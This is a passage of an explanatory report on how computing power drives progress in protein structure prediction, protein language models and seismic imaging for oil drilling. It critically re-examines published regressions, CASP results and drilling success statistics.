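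Most published scores come from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Laboratories tell the organizers about structures they have measured but not yet published. The organizers release only the sequences, research groups send in predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements. Because nobody can tune a program to the answers, CASP scores are more trustworthy than those from most tests that researchers choose themselves. But each round uses new proteins, so scores may change between rounds partly because the targets are easier or harder.

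### Searching for the lowest energy

The older method relies on physics. A protein usually folds into the shape with the lowest energy, so a program can generate many candidate shapes, estimate the energy of each and keep the one with the lowest. Rosetta, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, is the best-known example. It assembles a candidate from short pieces of known structures, swaps pieces at random, mostly keeps the swaps that lower the energy, and then adjusts individual atoms. It repeats this thousands of times from different random starts.

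One of the method's best models, made for the sixth CASP in 2004, had a typical error of 1.5 ångströms. Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* describes it as the first blind prediction to reach such accuracy without a related structure to copy.

Almost all the computation goes into the search, and the program must start again for each new protein. Rosetta@home spreads this work over tens of thousands of volunteers' computers. Random search has steeply diminishing returns, even when the program can recognize its best result. Suppose that the candidates' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 GDT_TS points. On average, the best of 10 candidates will be 7.7 points above the mean, the best of 100 will be 12.5 points above, the best of 1,000 will be 16.2 and the best of 10,000 will be 19.3. The gain from each tenfold increase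 in candidates shrinks from 4.8 points to 3.7 and then 3.1.

In practice the true scores are not available, so a program has to choose by estimated energy. If the estimate is poor, the program may generate an excellent candidate and discard it.

### Learning from structures and related sequences

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind entered in CASP in 2020, first searches databases for related proteins from other species and aligns their sequences. The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a compensating mutation in the other advantageous, for example because a larger amino acid needs a smaller neighbor. Positions that tend to change together across many species are therefore probably close together in space.

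The network keeps a set of numbers for every pair of positions in the chain and updates them repeatedly from the alignment. It also learns to make the pairs consistent with one another, since two amino acids that are both close to a third can't be far apart. A final part of the network turns this information into coordinates. The program then feeds its result back into the network for a few more rounds and estimates how accurate each part of the predicted structure is.

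Most of the computation happens once, in training, when the network learns from thousands of measured structures how sequences relate to shapes. Predicting another protein's structure then takes a database search and a few passes through the network. AlphaGo and the trained weather models moved computation into training in much the same way.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the median GDT_TS of the best prediction for each target was above 90 in the 2020 round. Many predictions were about as accurate as the experiments.

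### A regression with five models

Thompson, Ge and Manso reviewed about 200 papers on CASP entries but could calculate the computing power used for only five models, including AlphaFold 2 and its 2018 predecessor, AlphaFold 1. They measured computing power as the total number of operations, calculated from the hardware and its running time. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 6.7 GDT_TS points on targets with no related structure to use as a template. Computing power accounted for 87 percent of the variation in scores.

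The slope is uncertain because it is based on only five observations. With a standard error of 1.47 points, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 11 points. The researchers also had to estimate AlphaFold 1's computing power by multiplying that of a similar program, ProSPr, by four, and they warn that this may leave out much of the training. If the estimate is ten times too low, one of the five observations is off by a full tenfold step, and the line spans only about four and a half such steps.

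The growth figures are no more certain. The paper is inconsistent about how much computing power grew, implying increases of 29,000-fold, 58,000-fold and 100,000-fold. Its fitted growth rate is 0.39 orders of magnitude a year with a standard error of 0.51, so the data on five models don't establish that computing power rose over time. When the researchers compared changes from one model to the next, they found a slope of 7.5 points, close to the original, but they had only four such changes to work with.

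The main problem, as in chess and Go, is that methods changed along with computing power. AlphaFold 2 relied heavily on new ideas in network design.

### More computation for the same method

Another test in the same paper avoids this problem. Because the main sample was so small, Thompson, Ge and Manso also analyzed experiments in which the Rosetta@home group kept its method fixed and used more computing power to generate more candidate structures for each protein. They fitted separate lines for hard targets without templates, easy targets with good templates, and an intermediate group.

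The appendix's text and table disagree about the size of the improvement. According to the text, each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by 3 percent on hard targets, 8 percent on intermediate targets and 6 percent on easy targets. The table gives slopes of 0.003, 0.008 and 0.006. Its constants, between 0.32 and 0.77, show that it uses a scale from 0 to 1, so these slopes equal 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 GDT_TS points.

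The table's other statistics support the small slopes. In a regression with one input, the F statistic equals the slope divided by its standard error, squared. For the intermediate targets, the table gives a standard error of 0.001 and an F of 43. A slope of 0.008 fits these values, allowing for rounding, but a slope of 0.08 would give an F in the thousands.

That check would miss an error that had shrunk both the slope and its standard error tenfold, but the scatter around the lines rules this out fairly well. If the amounts of computation were evenly spaced, the printed slopes imply that the experiments covered about 2.5 to 3.5 tenfold increases in computation, which is a sensible range for such a test. Slopes ten times larger would imply a range of only about a doubling. The digits in the text and the table also match, so someone probably read 0.006 as 6 percent when it meant 0.6 points.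 Relative to the starting scores, the gains are about 1 percent.

| Targets | Gain per tenfold step, text | Gain per tenfold step, table (GDT_TS points) | Main regression's 6.7 points divided by the table's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 3% | 0.3 | 22 |
| Intermediate | 8% | 0.8 | 8 |
| Easy | 6% | 0.6 | 11 |

The main regression's slope is roughly ten times the effect of giving Rosetta more computation. It is about 22 times the effect on hard targets, which are the fairest comparison because the main regression also used targets without templates. The regression line rises by about 30 points between the least and the most computation among the five models, while the same increase at Rosetta's rates would have added between 1 and 4 points. Raising Rosetta's score on hard targets from its starting value of 32 to 90 would take well over a hundred tenfold increases in computation, so no conceivable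 computer could have reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy that way.

By this comparison, around nine-tenths of the slope that the regression assigns to computing power is due to changes in method and data, or to computation that only a new method could use. AlphaFold 2 may still have needed more computation than was available in 2015. Rosetta may also have been at a point where extra computation helped unusually little because it had already found the useful candidates. A direct test would be to train AlphaFold 2 many times with different amounts of computation, as Jones did with his Hex players.

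R-squared is again a poor measure of the size of the effect. In the Rosetta test, computing power explained 77 to 97 percent of the variation, as much as in the main regression, even though adding more of it barely changed the scores. Thompson, Ge and Manso point out that such high values are unsurprising when nothing else varies.

### CASP16 and the limits of the score

By 2024, predictions of single proteins had little room left to improve. Yuan and colleagues found that the best predictions in the sixteenth CASP had the correct overall fold for every target. They call the problem nearly solved for single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. The leading entry averaged 87.6 GDT_TS points over 84 domains, according to CASP's *groups analysis*.

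Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a small improvement between 2020 and 2022 and almost none by 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had been released. They think most predictions already agree with the measurements as well as experimental error allows. Some predictions were good enough to help laboratories correct their own structures. Groups were still reducing the number of poor predictions, which affects the average more than the median. Protein size was the main source of difficulty. Only three of the 21 targets on which nobody reached 90 points came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

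Networks that predict protein structure tend to straighten helices that are actually bent, and they often miss the shape changes that occur when a protein binds to another molecule or when scientists cut off part of its chain.

A slope fitted before this plateau can't continue. The regression line gives AlphaFold 2 a score of about 89 and rises 6.7 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, so the line would pass the maximum score of 100 in less than two more tenfold increases.

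Complexes of several proteins remain harder to predict than single proteins. Between 2020 and 2022, AlphaFold methods greatly improved predictions of which parts of the proteins touch. But *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (2025) classes more than 30 percent of the 2024 targets as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Complexes of an antibody and its antigen, the molecule it binds, were especially difficult. Animals make new antibodies during their lifetimes, so an antibody and its antigen have usually not evolved together, and related sequences contain few clues about where they meet.

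*Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes two remedies. One is AlphaFold 3's new design, which depends less on evolutionary information. The other is to run a network many times and choose among the results.

### Many runs of a trained network

Running AlphaFold again with a different random seed or different settings can produce a different shape. Researchers can therefore use more computation to generate more candidate shapes for each new protein, as they did with Rosetta, but AlphaFold is a much better source of candidates.

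For CASP16, a project called MassiveFold generated up to 8,040 models for each target with AlphaFold 2, and the organizers gave them to all the groups. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the extra models generally didn't bring predictions closer to the measured structures, although some weaker groups improved. Yuan and colleagues looked only at single proteins and 28 leading groups, and found that more than 60 percent of those groups did better with the extra models. The typical gain was smaller than the gain from learning how many copies of each protein a complex contained.

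These results probably understate what sampling can do, because the best groups had already generated many models of their own. Sampling clearly helped with one difficult target, a fragment of a bird virus protein that folds differently from the whole protein. At first only a few groups found the right shape, notably one that samples heavily. Another group then identified that shape among the models MassiveFold supplied.

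More computing power helps most on hard complexes. In *MassiveFold Data for CASP16‐CAPRI*, Raouraoua, Lensink and Brysbaert (2025) found the largest gains at most of the interfaces that were difficult for AlphaFold 2, which they could identify in advance from its confidence scores in an ordinary run. A center could therefore reserve its computing power for those complexes. The researchers also found that cutting the number of models from 8,040 to 2,475, about half an order of magnitude, reduced accuracy only slightly.

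Choosing the right model is harder than producing it. *Massive Sampling Strategy for Antibody–Antigen Targets in CAPRI Round 55 With MassiveFold* (2025) describes an earlier test in which the same three researchers generated more than 6,000 predictions for each of four targets, three of them antibody complexes. Each set included acceptable or better models, but the researchers couldn't identify the best ones from AlphaFold 2's confidence score.

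More runs add little until researchers have a better way to score the candidate structures. If one run in a thousand gives the right structure, 2,475 runs have a 92 percent chance of including at least one success, and 8,040 runs will almost certainly include one. But CASP lets a group submit only five models, and if the group has to pick them at random, its chance of submitting a correct one is about 0.5 percent in either case.

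### The first results from CASP17

The organizers designed the 2026 round around these weaknesses. They made immune complexes a separate category. According to CASP (2026), the previous results suggested a plateau. CASP reported that 269 groups had registered partway through the season.

A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories of an international protein structure prediction competition, including single proteins, immune complexes and protein complexes overall, according to Mao and Yang (2026) in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The results came out at the end of November 2026, for a conference in Rome. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel on an exascale Tianhe supercomputer and selects among the candidate structures they produce.

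This fits the view that heavy sampling helps with hard targets, but Mao and Yang give only ranks, so we can't tell how many points the sampling added. The team also gathered more evolutionary information and combined different networks, and either could explain part of its lead. Comparing CASP17's two stages wouldn't isolate the effect of sampling either, because in the second stage the organizers supplied MassiveFold models again but also told the groups how many copies of each protein a complex contained.

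### The Protein Data Bank

AlphaFold's training depends on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories around the world deposit the structures they measure. Rosetta, the older method, also uses the archive, since it takes its short pieces from known structures. The archive and the sequence databases kept growing during the years the regression covers, so the regression's slope probably includes some of the benefit of this extra data.

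RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds into complex shapes, gives an idea of what happens without such an archive. In CASP16, the same kinds of networks, applied to RNA with modern computing power, did no better than traditional methods. Both did very poorly when no related structure was available. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, but say RNA may also be inherently harder to predict.

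For proteins, the evidence is less clear. Yuan and colleagues found no significant link between a prediction's accuracy and whether a search of the archive found a template, but a network can learn from distant relatives that such a search misses. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* advises caution with truly novel proteins, because current methods have succeeded mainly on proteins with at least distant relatives among the known structures.

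General-purpose AI systems also rely on this stored knowledge. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Tong Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents that write and run their own code predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but far less accurately when they could not. Protein language models, which train on sequences alone, reduce the need for an alignment but still need measured structures to learn how sequence corresponds to shape.

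Laboratories are also still needed to test predictions. For CASP16, 56 experimental groups in 15 countries offered 103 structures as targets, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*. Kryshtafovych and colleagues see more training data as one of the two most promising routes to further progress, especially for proteins bound to small molecules such as drugs. The other is to combine networks with the older physical methods, which gave the best results in 2024 for both antibody complexes and RNA.

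## Protein language models and the effect of size

Laboratories have read billions of protein sequences but have measured far fewer structures. A protein language model trains on the sequences alone, much as the model behind a chatbot trains on text. Developers can therefore scale these models up further than weather networks, and have built some with up to 100 billion parameters.

### From hidden amino acids to harmful mutations

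ESM-2 is a widely used family of these models, with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. In training, a program hides 15 percent of the amino acids in a sequence, and the model assigns a probability to each of the 20 possible amino acids at every hidden position. ProGen3, from the company Profluent, learns mainly by predicting the next amino acid in the chain. In both cases, the loss at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual amino acid.

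A model like ESM-2 can also give a probability to a whole protein. A program hides each position in turn and averages the results:

ln p(sequence) = (1/L) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | all other positions)

Here L is the length of the chain and xᵢ is the amino acid at position i. Because this is an average, a sequence probability of 0.3 means the model typically gives the natural amino acid a probability of about 30 percent.

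The same probabilities provide a guess at the effect of a mutation:

score = ln p(mutant amino acid) − ln p(natural amino acid)

Suppose the model gives the natural amino acid at some position a probability of 0.40, a similar one 0.20 and a very different one 0.002. Replacing the natural amino acid with the similar one scores −0.7, and with the very different one −5.3. Natural selection has removed most harmful variants, so if an amino acid has a very low probability at a position, the protein probably doesn't tolerate it there.

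The *ProteinGym* benchmark tests such guesses against more than 250 laboratory experiments. In each experiment, researchers made many variants of a protein and measured a property such as its stability or how well cells carrying it grew. The benchmark compares the model's ranking of the variants with the measured ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's two ranks. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives about 0. With five variants, swapping two neighbors lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9. In the standard "zero-shot" test, the model has seen no laboratory measurements.

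### Where larger models stop helping

Larger models reach a lower training loss, and at first they also rank mutations better. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, list three families in which the second trend reverses:

| Family | Sizes that rank mutations better | Larger sizes that do worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 650 million and 3 billion | 15 billion |
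| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

The performance of protein language models plateaus at about 1 billion parameters and starts to decline at about 5 billion, according to a literature review on the blog arogozhnikov. The review draws on an analysis by Pascal Notin, the lead author of ProteinGym.

Small models now match models trained with much more compute. In the *HyPLM Technical Report* (2026), HyPLM-Flash reaches a correlation of 0.409 over 217 experiments. Three larger models, trained with 6 to 83 times as much compute, do not differ from it significantly. The comparison could have missed a difference of about 0.01, but that would be a small gain for 83 times the compute. Eris (2026), in *No Generation without Representation*, reached 0.390 with a model that took 40 GPU-hours to train.

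Part of the plateau may come from the benchmark. Carlin objects that the benchmark's headline score averages very different experiments. In some of them, engineers were adapting a protein to a new function, and the model gets no information about the molecule the protein was meant to bind. More training on natural sequences can't supply that information. This could explain why scores level off, but not why they fall.

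### Overconfidence

Hou and colleagues attribute the decline in larger models to the probabilities that models give natural sequences. Across 154 ProteinGym experiments, ESM-2 models ranked mutations best when they gave the natural sequence a probability of about 0.3, and did worse when the probability was higher or lower. Within the best range, models of all sizes did about equally well. Larger models give natural sequences higher probabilities, so they exceed this range for more proteins.

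In the laboratory, only about a fifth of mutations to the human protein PTEN are harmful. The smallest ESM-2 model gives nearly all PTEN mutations scores close to zero, while the largest gives most of them strongly negative scores. Both models' scores have correlations below 0.3 with the measurements. The 150-million-parameter model separates harmful mutations from harmless ones, and its scores have a correlation of 0.55 with the results of an experiment that measured growth.

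The loss can improve while the ranking gets worse, as the simplified calculation in the table shows. The calculation assumes that the other 19 amino acids share the remaining probability equally.

| Probability of the natural amino acid | Loss at that position | Score of any mutation there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | −2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −7.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −9.9 |

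Between the last two rows, the loss falls by only 0.009 while the score falls by 2.3. A difference that barely changes the loss can therefore change which of two positions looks more sensitive to mutation. Rank correlation does not depend on the overall size of the scores, so overconfidence lowers it only by distorting such comparisons. This agrees with the results of Hou and colleagues, who tested the two parts of the task separately. Models became worse at telling sensitive positions from tolerant ones once the sequence probability was too high, but their ranking of the 19 substitutes at a single position kept improving as the probability there rose.

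Hou and colleagues also compared the models with simple statistics from related proteins. ESM models predicted mutations best when their probabilities agreed with these evolutionary patterns, which happened mostly at moderate sequence probabilities. Counting how often each amino acid occurs at each position in related proteins gives an average correlation of about 0.36, not far below that of the best language models.

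Larger models do rank mutations in viral proteins better, but the explanation also accounts for this apparent exception. Viral proteins are scarce in the training data, so even large models give them low probabilities and haven't yet passed the optimum.

The evidence for this explanation is still mostly a pattern across existing models. Hou and colleagues recommend training future models to agree with evolutionary patterns. Training a large model this way would test the explanation directly.

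### Predictions that bypass the probabilities

If overconfident probabilities cause the decline, it should disappear when researchers make predictions without them. They can do this by fitting a regression from the model's embedding, the list of numbers it calculates for each position, to laboratory measurements. In *Reverse Distillation*, Catrina, Bepler and colleagues (2026) did this for ESM-2 and also tried to make the large models' embeddings easier to use. Their method keeps a smaller model's embedding and adds only the part of the larger model's embedding that a linear formula can't predict from the smaller one.

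| Average rank correlation over 28 experiments | 650 million | 3 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mutations, ordinary embedding | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.899 |
| Single mutations, reverse distillation | 0.885 | 0.893 | 0.904 |
| Double mutations, ordinary embedding | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.714 |
| Double mutations, reverse distillation | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.720 |

The largest model does best in every row, even with its ordinary embedding, as Hou and colleagues' explanation would suggest. But the gains are small. With reverse distillation, a 23-fold increase in model size adds 0.019 for single mutations and 0.032 for double ones. Some of the steadiness of these gains also comes from the method itself, because each larger embedding contains the smaller one.

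Overconfidence is probably not the only reason that size helps so little. VespaG, a small add-on to ESM-2, uses embeddings to reproduce mutation scores calculated from related proteins, but it also works best with the 650-million-parameter model, according to arogozhnikov. *PFMBench* (2025) trained small networks on ESM-2 embeddings for tasks such as predicting solubility and an enzyme's function. The 15-billion-parameter model beat one a hundredth its size on only five of eight tasks. ProTrek, a 650-million-parameter model also trained on structures and descriptions of function, beat the 15-billion-parameter model on six.

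Training on more specific data can also make up for a model's smaller size. *Boosting In-Silicon Directed Evolution with Fine-Tuned Protein Language Model and Tree Search* (2025) used ESM-2 to guide a search for improved proteins. Larger models generally guided the search better, but on most tasks even the 15-billion-parameter model did worse than a 35-million-parameter one with extra training on relatives of the protein being improved.

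### Fourteen years of sequences

In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested the effect of data while keeping model size fixed. They used 14 copies of a 120-million-parameter model, each trained on the sequences a public database contained in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Mutation prediction improved overall but got worse between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained about a billion sequences in that time. The best year's average correlation was 0.38.

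Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not run out of useful data. The variation from year to year is weak evidence for that, because the developers trained each model only once and some of the variation may be due to chance. Hou and colleagues compared five models that differed only in the random choices made during training, and for about a tenth of the proteins the sequence probabilities differed by a factor of more than 1.6.

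Laboratory measurements helped much more than new sequences. Fitting a regression to 10 percent of each experiment's results raised the average correlation to 0.52, and using 80 percent raised it to about 0.675. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the training and test sets could contain different mutations at the same position. When the two sets shared no positions, more measurements still helped, but newer sequence data did not consistently help.

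Their most striking case is beta-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that four experiments had tested with nearly the same mutations. Without measurements, the correlation rose from about 0.25 with the earliest data to more than 0.6 with the latest. A regression trained on one of the experiments reached about 0.6 with any of the 14 models. This comparison also favors the measurements, because predicting one laboratory's results from another's for the same mutations partly tests whether the laboratories agree.

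### ProGen3 and the design of new proteins

The best case for larger protein language models comes from tasks other than ranking mutations. ProGen3's largest version has 46 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion amino acids. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes itself as the first study to test in the laboratory how a model's size affects the proteins it generates.

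Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* (2025) reports that cells typically produced proteins from models of all sizes at levels comparable to natural proteins from the same family. Larger models did generate more varied proteins. Measured by the number of sequences that differed substantially from one another, the largest model's output was 59 percent more varied than the 3-billion-parameter version's and 198 percent more varied than the 339-million-parameter version's. Each tenfold increase in size multiplied variety by about 1.9 between the smallest and middle models, and by about 1.5 between the middle and largest. Returns were diminishing, but size still helped well beyond the point where mutation ranking had peaked.

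Larger ProGen3 models also gained more from laboratory data. Profluent trained the models further on a limited number of measurements to assign higher probabilities to better proteins. The largest model's correlation with measured results rose from 0.331 to 0.673. The larger models may have contained useful information that their original probabilities didn't reflect. Profluent sells access to its models and designs, so replication by another group would be valuable.

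### ESMFold2 and the choice of measure

Structure prediction also seems to keep benefiting from larger language models. In May 2026 the research organization Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which predicts structures from the embeddings of a language model called ESMC. The largest ESMC has 6 billion parameters and took 2.37 × 10²³ operations to train, according to AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*. That is about 240 times as many as the weather model GraphCast used, but about 1/2,000 of the estimate for Grok 4.

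Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the quality of predicted structures improves logarithmically with the language model's training compute, with no sign of the reversal seen in mutation ranking. Given only a single sequence, ESMFold2 predicted 50 percent of antibody-antigen complexes acceptably, compared with 47 percent for AlphaFold 3, which also used related sequences. Each figure has a margin of error of 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With related sequences, ESMFold2 reached 53 percent.

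Biohub also used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88 percent of the small designed proteins bound their targets, as did 15 to 29 percent of the antibody-based designs. These rates are evidence that the complete system is useful, but they don't isolate the effect of the language model's size. Outside scientists interviewed for *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) were impressed but had reservations. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University questioned how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones, a weakness of its predecessor. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT noted that Biohub had not directly compared ESMFold2 with some strong open-source competitors.

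ESMC's largest version is also one of the three models that did not differ significantly from HyPLM-Flash on ProteinGym. The same training run, with the same loss, supports a leading structure predictor but brings no measurable advantage in ranking mutations. A scaling law for training loss can't predict either result by itself, because the forecast also depends on how the scientific quantity of interest changes with the loss, and that relationship may flatten or reverse. Ordinary language models present the same problem. Spinner and colleagues cite an analysis by Lourie and colleagues (2025) of 46 language-model tasks, in which performance improved predictably with scale on only 39 percent.

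Measuring the quantity of interest directly is safer, but a trend in small models may still not hold for larger ones. ESM-2's ranking of mutations improved with size up to 650 million parameters, so a curve fitted to those models would have wrongly predicted further gains at 15 billion.

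## Seismic imaging and the success rate of oil drilling

Oil companies use computers to turn recorded echoes into a picture of underground rock. Geologists study the picture for places where oil might have collected, and the company decides whether to drill. Drilling records show how many wells found oil or gas, but not how accurate the pictures were, so the return to computing power is harder to measure here than for temperature forecasts or protein structures.

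### From echoes to a picture

At sea, a survey ship fires an air gun, and the sound travels down through the water and into the rock. Wherever it meets a boundary between different layers, part of it reflects back to receivers that the ship tows behind it. If the sound travels at speed v and returns after time t, a flat boundary lies at

depth = v t / 2

An echo that returns after 2 seconds at 3,000 meters per second comes from 3 kilometers down.

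A single recording is noisy, so crews collect many, using sources and receivers at different distances on either side of the same midpoint. A program corrects for the different path lengths and then averages the recordings, a step called stacking. Averaging 64 recordings reduces random noise to one-eighth of its level in a single recording.

Stacking puts flat layers in the right place, but oil tends to collect where layers bend or break. Bohi explains in *Changing Productivity in U.S. Petroleum Exploration and Development* (1998) that the echo from a sloping layer does not come from directly below the midpoint, so the picture shows the layer in the wrong position. A calculation called migration moves each echo to where it came from, but it requires a map of how fast sound travels through each part of the rock.

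A 2D survey records along a line and produces a vertical slice. Some echoes come from rock to either side of the line, and their positions have to be assumed. A 3D survey covers an area and records sound arriving from many directions, so it can locate these echoes. Geologists can also cut the 3D volume horizontally to see features such as ancient river channels. In the early years, the main obstacle to using 3D surveys was that companies had too little computing power to process so much data.

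### Reverse-time migration and full-waveform inversion

Simpler forms of migration treat sound as if it traveled along narrow rays. Reverse-time migration simulates the whole wave. A program sends the air gun's sound forward through the speed map, then plays the recorded echoes backward into the same map from the receivers. At a real boundary, the two simulated waves are in the same place at the same time. The program therefore multiplies them at every point x and adds up the results over time:

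I(x) = Σ S(x, t) R(x, t)

Here S is the wave from the air gun, R is the wave from the reversed echoes and I is the brightness of the image. The program repeats this for every shot and adds the images together.

If the speed map is wrong, the image will be blurred or misplaced. Full-waveform inversion corrects the map. The program starts with a rough map m, simulates what the receivers should have recorded and calculates the mismatch:

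J(m) = ½ Σ (simulated − recorded)²

The program runs the mismatch backward through the map to calculate how changing the speed at each point would affect the total mismatch, J. It then adjusts all the speeds slightly and repeats the process. It usually begins with low frequencies, because at high frequencies it can easily match a simulated wave to the wrong peak in the recording.

Researchers introduced the method in the late 1970s, but computers took decades to become powerful enough for it. In *Seismic wavefield imaging of Earth's interior across scales*, Tromp credits high-performance computing and better numerical methods with making it practical in three dimensions.

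### Why sharper images cost so much

A wave's length is its speed divided by its frequency, so higher-frequency waves are shorter and can show thinner layers. As a rule of thumb, geologists can separate the top and bottom of a layer if it is at least a quarter of a wavelength thick. A wave of 30 cycles per second (hertz) traveling at 3,000 meters per second is 100 meters long, so the layer must be at least 25 meters thick.

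The simulation divides the rock into cells and needs several of them per wavelength. Doubling the highest frequency halves the width of a cell. As in a weather model, this means eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps, so the work grows 16-fold:

work ∝ f³ × f = f⁴

where f is the highest frequency.

Suppose a block of rock is 10 kilometers long, 10 wide and 5 deep, and sound travels through it at 1,500 to 4,500 meters per second. Suppose also that the simulation grid has five cells per shortest wavelength, a wave can cross at most half a cell per time step, and each recording lasts 8 seconds.

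| Highest frequency | Cell width | Cells | Time steps | Cell updates per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hertz | 20 m | 62.5 million | 3,600 | 2.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 30 hertz | 10 m | 500 million | 7,200 | 3.6 × 10¹² |
| 60 hertz | 5 m | 4 billion | 14,400 | 5.8 × 10¹³ |

Reverse-time migration takes two simulations per shot. If each update takes 50 operations, a survey of 10,000 shots at 30 hertz requires 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A 20-petaflop machine (20 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) running at 5 percent of full speed would need an hour. At 60 hertz it would need 16 hours.

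Full-waveform inversion takes much longer because it needs several simulations per shot and repeats them over many rounds (*Seismic HPC FWI Sizing Worksheet*). With three simulations per shot and 50 rounds, the same machine would need 75 hours at 30 hertz and 50 days at 60 hertz.

By the fourth-power rule, a tenfold increase in computing power raises the highest frequency by a factor of 1.8 and makes the thinnest visible layer 44 percent thinner. The computation required can grow faster if the company also places its shots closer together to match the finer grid, because the number of shots then grows with the square of the frequency and the total computation with its sixth power. Using larger grid cells where sound travels faster would reduce the computation.

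Computing power can't recover detail that the survey did not record. Rock absorbs high frequencies more than low ones, so echoes from deep layers may contain little above a certain frequency, however finely the company simulates them.

### Oil companies' supercomputers

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* gives the capacity of three companies' computers over 21-year periods. The last column expresses the growth as a number of tenfold increases.

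| Company | Period | Capacity at start | Capacity at end | Tenfold steps a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | 1998–2019 | 79 gigaflops | 26 petaflops | 0.26 |
| Chevron | 1991–2012 | 75 gigaflops | 2 petaflops | 0.21 |
| BP | 1999–2020 | 100 gigaflops | 20 petaflops | 0.25 |

NOAA's computing capacity grew by 0.18 steps a year, and each of these companies eventually owned a more powerful machine than the one NOAA used for US weather forecasts. Running at 5 percent of full speed, BP's 2020 computers could finish a 30-hertz migration in an hour, while its 1999 computers would have needed about 23 years.

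If BP had used all its growth in computing power to raise the frequency of its images, the frequency could have increased 21-fold under the fourth-power rule, or less than eightfold under the sixth-power rule. In practice, companies also used the growth to process larger surveys and to replace simple migration with full simulations.

### The BP regression

Thompson, Ge and Manso compared BP's computing capacity with its success in drilling offshore wildcat wells, which are exploratory wells outside any known field. They chose offshore wells because seismic imaging is the main method of investigation there. Each of their 33 observations covers the wells drilled in one year within one range of depths.

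They found that the success rate rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power. They also estimated that if computing power had stayed constant, the rate would have fallen by 14 points a year, because companies drill the easiest places first. After they removed this trend, computing power accounted for 85 percent of the remaining variation in the success rate.

These results imply that BP's success rate was falling. In the fitted trend, the company's computing power grew by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Each tenfold increase adds 43 percentage points to the success rate, so this growth adds about 10 points a year. Depletion takes away 14 points a year, so the rate falls by about 4 points a year, or 86 points between 1999 and 2020. A fall that large is possible only if BP started with a nearly perfect success rate. To keep the rate constant, BP would have had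 to double its computing power about every 11 months, but each doubling actually took about 16 months.

The regression also fits so well because of the adjustment, which may account for most of the variation that computing power appears to explain. Removing a fall of 14 points a year means adding 14 points for each year that passes, or 280 points after 20 years. Even if BP's real success rate had been 40 percent every year, the adjusted rate would have risen by 14 points a year alongside computing power. A regression would then have found a slope of about 61 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a high R-squared.

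The fitted line also produces impossible success rates. If the regression measures capacity in gigaflops, as the growth estimates do, the line gives 86 percent at BP's 1999 capacity and 314 percent at its 2020 capacity. Thompson, Ge and Manso acknowledge that adjusted rates can exceed 100 percent. The typical observation is 37 percentage points from the line. This is a large error, since success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent would typically be only 29 points from their average.

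BP's computing power grew so steadily that the year alone accounts for 94 percent of the variation in its logarithm, which makes the effects of computing power and time hard to separate. The estimates of 43 and 14 points therefore depend on times when capacity was above or below its trend, typically by a factor of about 2.3. A few lucky wells after BP bought a new machine could change both estimates considerably. When the researchers compared changes between observations, the slope fell to 22 points.

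The researchers had planned to study four companies. They dropped ExxonMobil and Total because they had too few observations for either, and Chevron because they didn't trust its data, which showed a huge unexplained fall in 1992 and frequent jumps between 0 and 100 percent. They may have been right to reject the Chevron data, but with only BP left, they couldn't test whether its result was typical. The well records also come from a US archive, while BP's computers presumably served its exploration worldwide.

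### Wells drilled with and without 3D surveys

Comparing wells that companies drilled with and without 3D surveys avoids the problem of two long trends. Bohi collected several such comparisons from the 1990s:

| Company and area | Type of well | Success with 3D | Success without 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoco, worldwide | Exploration | 48% | 13% |
| Exxon, Gulf of Mexico | Exploration | 70% | 43% |
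| Exxon, UK North Sea | Exploration | 47% | 36% |
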